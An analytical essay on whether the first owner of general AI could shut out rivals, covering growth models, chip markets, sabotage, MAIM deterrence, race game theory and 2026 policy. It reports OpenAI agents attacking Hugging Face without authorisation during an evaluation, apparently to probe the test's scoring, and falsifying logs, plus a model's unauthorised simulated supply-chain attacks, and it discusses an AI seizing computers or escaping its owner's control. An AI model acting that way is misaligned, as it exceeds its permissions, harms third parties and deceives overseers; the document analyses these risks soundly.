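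A shortage of chips limits the flywheel, because the leader can't use more AI than it has hardware to run. But the shortage also protects the leader, which can spend its extra income on more hardware than the poorer follower can buy. In the same example, the logarithmic gap doubles about once a year when chips are plentiful, and about every four and a half years when chips are scarce and reinvestment is strong.

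Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The table gives the share of runs in which the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years:

| Length of the initial advantage | Investment adjusts quickly | Investment adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

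In about a fifth of the runs, the follower was on course to catch up completely.

These percentages depend on how Sytsma sampled the parameter a, so they aren't probabilities. He drew it evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which meant that about five runs in eight began with self-reinforcing research. Those runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached a hundredfold gap. The leader reached that gap in about 78% of runs with self-reinforcing research, but only about 5% of runs without it. The 5% figure is much more relevant for someone who doubts that a bloc's research lead would be self-reinforcing.

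The upper limit of 0.5 also depends on a guess about leakage. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automation would speed up software research, then assumed that a quarter of the speed-up would remain as a gap between the blocs after copying. If the whole speed-up leaked, it would give no reason for *a* to be positive. The model doesn't show that anyone could keep advances secret, only what would follow if they did.

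A hundredfold gap also takes years to develop. Sytsma's shorter article, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 10 years with self-reinforcing research and 14.5 years without it, although a few runs took only three. A follower a few months behind would have many chances to automate its own research in that time. It could also use restrictions to resist. Sytsma's strongest package, used after the leader had become five times as rich, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without self-reinforcing research but only 12% of the runs with it.

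Sytsma acknowledges that the model assumes AI can replace human labour completely, works reliably and obeys its owner, and that it leaves out third countries, alliances and wars. Its equations are linear, and he notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap could settle at a very large size instead of growing forever. He also says that a decisive economic advantage doesn't by itself let the leader coerce anyone.

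A follower 100 times poorer than the leader could still own a general AI, but it would have great trouble building a better one. If the leader spent 10% of its income on hardware, it would spend as much in one year as the follower earned in ten.

### One country against the rest

Davidson's model, in which larger economies grow faster, relies on a similar feedback. Suppose growth rates are proportional to size, and one country produces 60% of world output while the others, which trade among themselves, produce 40%. By the time the country's output has grown tenfold, the others' output has grown only two and a half times, and the country's share has reached 86%. If the country had started with 40%, the others would have outgrown it.

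No country makes everything it needs, which is an obstacle for a country that wants to leave the others behind. The Forethought essay gives the example of the United States having to rediscover everything the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines before it could produce more chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that started with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards. It could use this position to demand trade terms that preserved its lead, or withdraw from trade gradually to avoid the crash.

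A leading country's allies might refuse to join a bloc that leaves other countries behind, for fear of being left behind later themselves. If 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and exclude the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later exclude the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could overcome this fear, and that a single country wouldn't face the problem because its government could stop regions from breaking away.

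Stopping others from copying would take so much effort that he thinks the most likely version is a coalition of the United States and its allies shutting out authoritarian countries. The coalition's members already produce more than half of world output. Because the allies would also have AI, this is quite different from a single first owner deciding who gets it.

One commenter on the Forethought essay thought that even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. Avoiding attack and blockade seems at least as hard as getting the head start.

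### The 10,000-fold estimate in 2026

A company would need a much larger gain than a country to outcompete the rest of the world. In KatjaGrace's 2014 post, Christiano estimated that a billion-dollar team would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to do so. That would make it equivalent to a $10 trillion project, which is still only a tenth of world output, using Sytsma's round figure of about $100 trillion.

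The leading AI companies are no longer billion-dollar teams. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. If we use that as a rough budget, the required gains are much smaller:

| Size to reach | Gain needed from $1 billion | Gain needed from $65 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion, which Christiano thought was less than the world's militaries | 1,000 times | 15 times |
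| $10 trillion, his original estimate | 10,000 times | about 150 times |
| $100 trillion, the whole world economy | 100,000 times | about 1,500 times |

Christiano's estimate has fallen from just over 13 doublings to just over seven. A software intelligence explosion could plausibly double software quality seven times within a year.

But software that is 150 times as good doesn't make a company 150 times as productive. Most of the world's output also requires land, machines, energy or people, and a large increase in the supply of thinking would lower its price. Relative to the world, a leading AI company is now 65 times as large as Christiano's team, but its rivals have grown too, and it may be no larger than the next AI company.

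One reader objected that the 10,000-fold requirement was too high, because a project could dominate by controlling a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano answered that AI seemed better suited to production than to war, which needs a lot of equipment and many people. He thought a project could more realistically come to dominate through a change in what is valuable. If people suddenly discovered that AI research mattered more than almost anything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

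He didn't think this was very likely, and it works only if the change surprises people. Investors and governments have since noticed that AI research might be valuable, but the speed of progress could still surprise them.

### Controlling what rivals need

An owner that can't outproduce the world might still get hold of the few things every rival needs, most obviously chips. Davidson suggests that a company which automated AI research first could buy most of the world's supply, because its better software would earn more from each chip and its demonstrations would attract investors. A twofold capability gap is enough to win an auction. If a rival can earn $3 an hour from a chip and the leader can earn $6, the leader can offer $4 and still make a profit, while the rival would lose money at that price.

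The leader also needs the money to bid. Spending on cloud infrastructure was running at about $410 billion a year in late 2025, according to figures in Sytsma's report. That is more than six times Anthropic's reported revenue, so a company of Anthropic's size would have to borrow heavily or persuade investors to pay.

Buying up AI chips would also be slow. If the world's stock doubled in a year and one company bought every new chip, it would own only a little more than half of the stock at the end. Rivals would keep the chips they already had, and a company such as Google, which designs its own, has no reason to sell them to a competitor. In a four-month takeoff, the leader could buy only a small part of the total, and a slower takeoff would give its rivals time to raise money and bid against it.

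The leader could also hire its rivals' best researchers. This would hurt the rivals most if they still depended on people and the leader didn't, since the leader could pay the researchers to do nothing. But it would have to make the offers before the rivals automated their research, and some people would refuse.

Economists use the term "complementary assets" for the other things a company needs to make money from an invention, such as factories, customers and electricity. These assets could help either the first owner of a general AI or its rivals. An AI company that owned the robots, power stations and data centres might keep its position even after others had copied its software. But other companies now own nearly all the world's factories, which are spread over many countries. Davidson thinks that if several AI companies compete to direct the work in these factories, the factory owners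 might keep most of the profit. An AI company with no competitors could charge monopoly prices and might tell its AIs not to help customers copy the new machines.

Governments already restrict one of these inputs. Since 2022, the United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China. A company can refuse to sell its own products, but only a state can forbid everyone in the country to sell. It can do so without leading in AI, as long as its companies or allies control an important step in making chips.

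Export controls haven't stopped Chinese developers from competing. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 while subject to the controls, and *Decisive Economic Advantage* attributes its apparent success in matching American models to greater efficiency. Chinese open models have since stayed within months of the leaders. They might have been closer with more chips, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. The controls might also have more effect after AI automates research, because the number of chips would then limit how many AI researchers a developer could run.

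A company could ask its government to exclude rivals at home as well. Davidson mentions lobbying for favourable regulation, and making the government so reliant on the company's services that it hesitates to break the company up. Safety rules could also exclude rivals. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, one reader argued that general AI could be turned into a weapon and that governments should control sales of its components as they control tank parts. There are good safety reasons for such a rule, but it would also benefit whoever already had the components and a licence.

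Lobbying depends more on political influence than on a lead in capability, and it works only within the government's jurisdiction. A licensing law in California or Washington wouldn't stop a lab in Beijing. A government that writes rules for an industry can also apply them to the market leader.

### Disabling rival projects

Some theorists think that a sufficiently superior AI could disable rival projects. Yudkowsky suggested that it could seize poorly defended computers and hold them against other AIs. Each computer it took would add to its computing power and leave less for the others. It could also run many copies of itself and find weaknesses that no human expert knew about. It would have few targets, because only a handful of projects have enough chips to compete.

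One reader of KatjaGrace's post argued that a dominant AI could interfere with a rival's hardware without harming people, and compared this to police action rather than war. The same reader thought the dominant AI could tolerate other AIs as long as none became too powerful. Another reader doubted that it could ever find all the others, because a small AI might hide for thousands of years.

Current hacking tests give only limited support to the idea that the first owner could stop its rivals by hacking them. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access. The tests had no human defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. A leading AI company would be a much harder target and would have its own AI to help with defence.

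The gaps between developers today are also small. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, although Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later beat that trend. At the 4.7-month rate, the AI of a developer two months ahead can complete tasks about 1.3 times as long as its rival's AI can. The length would have to double every nine days for a two-month lead to give a hundredfold advantage. Nobody knows how large a gap an attacker would need, but a factor of 1.3 is unlikely to be enough.

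Another objection is that an AI may not acquire all the necessary skills at once. A reader of KatjaGrace's post imagined a hedge fund with an AI that was superb at hacking and trading. Competitors would notice the fund's strange profits, and investigators would arrive before the AI had learned to influence politicians or protect itself from being switched off. The objection assumes that the remaining skills take a long time to learn, which a believer in hard takeoff would dispute.

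Sabotage may only delay a rival, since a company with backups can repair its systems and start again. A month's delay would hardly matter in a soft takeoff, but it might give the leader all the time it needed in a hard one. Even then, the owner would have to accept the legal and military risks of attacking a rival, and when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it did not attack the Soviet Union.

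### Whether the owner would be in control

All these plans assume that the AI does what its owner wants. Several incidents in 2026 give reason to doubt this. METR reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation in July. OpenAI hadn't authorised the attack, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test would score the agents.

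In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such an attack reaches its target through software the target relies on. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters against hacking were off during the test, so these rates don't describe the product customers use.

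The two cases show that developers can't yet rely on their agents to stay within limits, and that on this measure the more capable model was worse. Neither case shows an AI trying to take power. An owner that used an AI to disable its rivals would have to give it wide freedom to attack other people's computers, and these agents have already exceeded their limits in doing that. The AI might hit the wrong target and provoke a war, and if it could shut out every rival project, it might also be able to shut out its owner.

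Even if the AI obeyed its owner, the owner would have to choose whether to shut others out. Selling access is profitable, and a company with revenue of $65 billion a year would give up more than $32 billion of it by closing to customers for six months. Davidson notes that shutting other democracies out of trade would make everyone poorer, including Americans, and would conflict with values many Americans hold.

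Even an owner that wasn't greedy for power might want to block others if it believed that a careless rival was about to build an AI that would kill everyone. If it trusted its own system and had only weeks to decide, stopping the rival could seem responsible.

Bostrom thought that an AI with a decisive strategic advantage would be more likely than a group of people to use it to set up a single world authority. A reader of KatjaGrace's post suggested one possible reason. The United States probably wouldn't have accepted a 50% chance of destruction for a 50% chance of world dominance, but an AI that cared only about the average outcome might have.

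### A company, a state or the AI itself

"The first owner" can mean a company, the state that governs it or, if control fails, the AI. They would have different means of blocking rivals:

| Who decides | Means it has | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Company | withholding, buying inputs, lobbying, illegal sabotage | regulation, seizure by the state, competitors |
| State | export controls, taking over companies, military force | other states, domestic opposition, its own companies' wish to sell |
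| AI | whatever systems and machines it controls | people or other AIs that are still strong enough to resist |

Concentration of power at one level doesn't guarantee it at another. A company could sell copies of its AI to thousands of organisations that use them for conflicting purposes. The AI would then do most of the world's intellectual work, but no single party would direct that work. Similarly, the United States might have been able to dominate other countries with its early atomic bombs, but, as KatjaGrace remarks, the small group that built them would have found it hard to do so.

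A company seems best placed to keep a secret but worst placed to use force. Davidson expects a company to leak less than a country and to coordinate better, but he thinks the government would have to stay out of the way while the company built enough industry to threaten national security. A state, by contrast, has an army and the power to make laws, but its companies, officials and voters want different things.

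Davidson worries that a small group could seize power in the leading country and use obedient AIs to run the government and much of the economy. The group would then have a state's power to block rivals, without needing thousands of people to agree.

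## Allowing for what rivals and governments would do in return

An owner that set out to shut down its rivals, or only seemed about to, would give them a reason to shut it down first. Its own government would usually be best placed to do this, since the company's staff, bank accounts and most important data centres are probably on that government's territory.

### The owner's own government

Kokotajlo has doubted that a company could take over the world just by selling its products, however good they were. He expected such a company to attract so much attention that a government would nationalise or tax it, or competitors would copy it.

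A government can stop a company without a good AI of its own, by cutting off a data centre's electricity, freezing the company's accounts or arresting its directors. To escape the regulation or break-up that Scott Alexander expected, an owner would have to become stronger than the state before the state noticed.

The US military spends more than ten times Anthropic's reported revenue of $65 billion a year. To grow tenfold, a company has to double a little over three times, which takes more than three years if it doubles every year and more than three months if it doubles every month. But a company can't double its factories, guards and power stations every month just because its software is improving that fast. Its software could go through a whole takeoff while the company still depended on a power line that the government can switch off, unless its AI found some other way to protect it.

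The government may not want to switch off the first general AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that believed this might protect the leading company and help it against foreign competitors.

A government might also take over the leading company. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended building a general AI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. A government that nationalised the company could give it chips from domestic competitors, which would increase its lead over foreign ones. Nationalisation would end the company's control of its AI, but it could make a monopoly by the country more likely.

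If the government made the owner give its model's weights to three domestic competitors, the owner's head start over them would shrink to the time they needed to get the model running. No single company could then decide who got general AI. Foreign rivals would still be behind, though they would have four companies to steal the weights from instead of one.

A nationalised project would also put a few officials in charge of the AI, which could end democracy in the winning country even if it had raced in the name of democracy. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that an AI able to defeat foreign armies would give the people controlling it a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, making a coup far more likely.

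### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A foreign government can threaten to sabotage an AI project, even though it can't simply switch off the power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would disable any rival project that seemed likely to give its owner lasting dominance. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side dared to start a nuclear war because the other could retaliate. A state that expected to lose its data centres would have little reason to bid for dominance.

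By their reasoning, other states are in danger however the bid turns out. If the leading state loses control of its AI, the AI may threaten everyone, and if it keeps control, the state itself can threaten everyone. They expect a threatened state to escalate in steps:

1. It spies on the project, for instance by hacking the developers' phones and workplace messages.
2. It secretly steals weights, corrupts training runs or makes chips fail more often.
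3. It openly attacks data centres or their power plants by hacking, or deletes code.
4. It bombs the data centres or power plants.
5. It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI, or widens the war.

Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. Training runs often give disappointing results for ordinary reasons, so a developer might not realise someone had interfered.

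The threat works only if rivals can see the bid coming, reach the project's computers and act in time. The argument that they can reach the computers is the most convincing. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could attack it during construction, and disloyal employees could damage it afterwards.

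To make the standoff safer, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, so that nobody bombs one that only runs chatbots. States would agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable.

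The main criticism is that rivals might not see the bid coming. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal suggests. Rendall and colleagues explain that this is partly because tests of AI are imprecise. Governments can count planes and missiles, but two governments might disagree about which of them is ahead in AI.

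According to *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, such schemes also assume that there is a point at which others can detect a project and stop it before it produces smarter-than-human AI. If the warning signs appear only after that point, a rival that waits for proof will be too late, and one that acts without proof may attack ordinary research.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that states would be willing to attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with another nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were clearly going through an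 intelligence explosion.

In reply to such criticism, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival built an insurmountable lead. They want governments to agree on measures that would turn the urge to sabotage into stable deterrence. That is a reasonable answer to people who think sabotage is too dangerous to plan for, but it doesn't help a government that finds out about a rival's lead too late.

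### Sabotage during a hard takeoff

A hard takeoff leaves the data centres within reach but makes the bid harder to detect and gives rivals less time to respond. In a software intelligence explosion, the AI improves while running on chips that its owner already has, so satellite images wouldn't show any new construction.

Sabotage is also much more useful to a follower early in a takeoff than late. In the earlier example of accelerating growth, k was 0.25 and the follower was four months behind. Suppose the follower's government halts the leader's work for two months, starting at month 18, while its own developer carries on. The leader's advantage falls from 10 times to 3.8. If the same stoppage starts at month 22, the advantage falls from 485 times but is still about 66. By then the leader might also be able to prevent the attack.

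A rival that understood this would want to strike early, possibly before the takeoff began, when it would have the least evidence that one was coming. Katzke and Futerman also expect any attack to come before superintelligence exists. They argue that if rivals could still deter its owner afterwards, the advantage wouldn't be decisive. They think a threatened state might gamble that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war.

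### Could a takeoff stay secret?

Katzke and Futerman think a state could hardly hide a project of this size, because rivals could monitor its energy use, buildings, supply chains and researchers. Their argument is convincing that rivals could detect a project, but less convincing that they could tell how far it had got. From outside, a data centre where AIs are redesigning themselves looks much like one where they answer customers' questions, and its owner would probably have built it before the takeoff started.

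AIs that do research are easier to keep quiet than human researchers. A company can monitor everything they write, confine them to its own computers and erase their memories. It could move most of its human researchers to other projects and tell the rest only what they needed to know. If one of these people announced an intelligence explosion, outsiders might take it for the usual hype unless they saw internal records.

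A company that kept its best model secret could still sell older ones to pay for its chips. It would be harder to keep that secret from foreign spies than from the public, especially over several years.

Good security could also make an attack more likely. Rivals can keep up with a project by spying on it and copying its work, but Katzke and Futerman warn that they may attack it if they can't. A leader could avoid this danger if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence could do, if it deceived them about its progress, or if they thought they were likely to win. But rivals would expect to win only if the race were very close, and then the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

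### When the race itself is the danger

Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. These are the two main assumptions behind racing, but Katzke and Futerman argue that they make racing extremely dangerous. Rivals would have a reason to attack, and an AI able to defeat the world's armies would be catastrophic if it escaped control. Such an advantage would probably also require the AI to improve very fast, leaving little time to work out how to control each new version.

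States might race anyway because each fears that the other will. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence because that carries the lower risk.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) represents the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. The table shows what one state gains in each case. The numbers are illustrative, and those in the first row are already reduced to account for the risks of a race between two states.

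| | Neither races | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Trust dilemma | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the trust dilemma, holding back is the better choice if the state thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The two rows differ mainly in whether racing alone is better than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman think racing alone is much worse, because even then the state faces war, loss of control and the end of its democracy.

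Another reason to doubt the reward for racing alone, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, is that the winner may not get a decisive lead. They picture AI advancing through numbered levels, where an AI at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. To get many levels ahead, the owner would have to prevent theft and sabotage, and they put today's AI companies at only about level 2 or 3 of RAND's five security levels. They also cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies to argue that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, which take time to build.

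The argument about levels is strongest if takeoff is slow. In a hard takeoff, a rival four months behind could easily be fifteen levels behind. Theft and slow weapons production remain obstacles at any takeoff speed, although a leader that only wanted to disable a few data centres might need very few new weapons.

According to Rendall and colleagues, China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, a US push to get there first could start the race that the United States fears. A country that believed a rival's AI could soon destroy its nuclear weapons might also be quicker to use them in a crisis, even if that belief was mistaken.

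### When a pause would pay

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when self-interest would lead two states to stop developing superintelligence. Each state can pause, or race and accept a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. Their choices depend on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is and how bad a catastrophe would be.

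A simplified version shows how these factors interact. Let a safe win be worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −C, and suppose the two states are exactly level:

1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning later, which is worth 0.5.
2. If one races alone, suppose it is certain to finish first. It has an 85% chance of a safe win and a 15% chance of catastrophe, which is worth 0.85 − 0.15C.
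3. Racing alone is therefore better than a mutual pause if C is below about 2.3.

If the loser shares enough of the benefits to make a safe loss worth 0.3, a mutual pause is worth 0.65 and the threshold falls to about 1.3. States then prefer to pause at a lower level of fear of catastrophe. But in this version, a state gains nothing by pausing alone if its rival is definitely racing, so even a frightened state would want proof that the other had stopped.

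In the full model, both states may pause, both may race, both may be willing to pause only if they trust each other, or the leader may pause out of caution while the follower races to overtake it. A race is most likely when the states are nearly level and the winner takes everything. Belief in a hard takeoff increases the expected prize. The United States and China also seem to be months rather than years apart, so under the model they would probably race unless they strongly feared catastrophe.

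Roussel and colleagues think that fear is growing. They cite polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the polling measures public opinion rather than government policy, and their paper hasn't been peer reviewed.

### Coalitions of followers

Followers could also work together. Christiano has argued that companies that trade with one another would outpace one that kept its discoveries to itself. Nearly every project relies on other people's private innovations and has to pay for them, and a company that refuses to sell its own has less money for chips. To have more compute than everyone else combined, a company would need a large share of the world's spending. He thought anything that large would be a coalition of states rather than a single project.

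Kokotajlo replied that the leader would use the coalition's discoveries unless the coalition kept them secret, which would require something close to a worldwide embargo. One company can keep secrets from the rest of the economy, but a coalition that includes much of the economy has far more people who might leak or sell them. He also thought such coalitions rarely form. The second- to tenth-strongest countries could together defeat the strongest, but they don't usually try. He expected two or three alliances of similar strength instead.

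Christiano's point about money matters less in a takeoff of a few months, because a company can live on its investors' money for that long. Kokotajlo's objection matters less if the coalition withholds chips, which are easier to withhold than ideas. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. But an embargo wouldn't stop an AI from improving itself on the chips its owner already had. It would be most useful in a slower takeoff, when the leader needed to buy more.

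### What governments and laboratories did in 2026

In late September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping of China, the White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they would meet for the dialogue by November. The channel had no start date. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), it was also unclear which incidents would trigger a warning and what information the two sides would share.

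Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. In November, more than six weeks after the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun and the countries were establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

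The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an AI accidentally shut down a foreign hospital. It is less likely to reveal a takeoff, because a government that hoped to win would have good reason not to tell its rival that its AI had started to improve itself rapidly.

Trump and the heads of six technology companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). An auditor who came once a year could miss an entire four-month takeoff. Evaluators who work inside a company could notice one much sooner. Anthropic committed to admitting them in September, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators would help governments respond only if they could test the newest internal models and immediately report what they found.

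Even a company monitoring its own AIs can take days to understand what they have done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that the company found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its agents were probably responsible. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the agents had falsified logs to hide their activity.

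### Days to detect, decide and act

The Cuban missile crisis gives a rough idea of how quickly a government can respond to a secret threat. The United States discovered the missiles about a month after the first arrived. President Kennedy took six days to announce a blockade, and the navy began enforcing it two days later. Agreements take longer. The United Nations discussed the Baruch Plan for six months and never adopted it.

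The table uses these cases for the second row and for the time needed to negotiate a pause. The other figures are guesses. Each response starts on the first day of the takeoff, and four months counts as 120 days.

| Response | Days to detect, decide and act | 7-day takeoff | 4-month takeoff | 1-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's government cuts the power after a warning from evaluators inside the company | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 | 1 day to spare | 114 days to spare | 359 days to spare |
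| Rival state with good spies carries out an attack it has already prepared | 30 + 6 + 2 = 38 | 31 days late | 82 days to spare | 327 days to spare |
| Rival state notices public signs, then prepares an attack | 90 + 30 + 60 = 180 | 173 days late | 60 days late | 185 days to spare |
| States negotiate a pause and set up inspections | 90 + 180 + 90 = 360 | 353 days late | 240 days late | 5 days to spare |

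Responding with a few days to spare may not be enough, because the AI would already be close to its full strength. Governments could respond faster if they decided in advance what evidence would make them act. In a seven-day takeoff, a rival state that had done this would still be 25 days late unless it also detected the takeoff much sooner.
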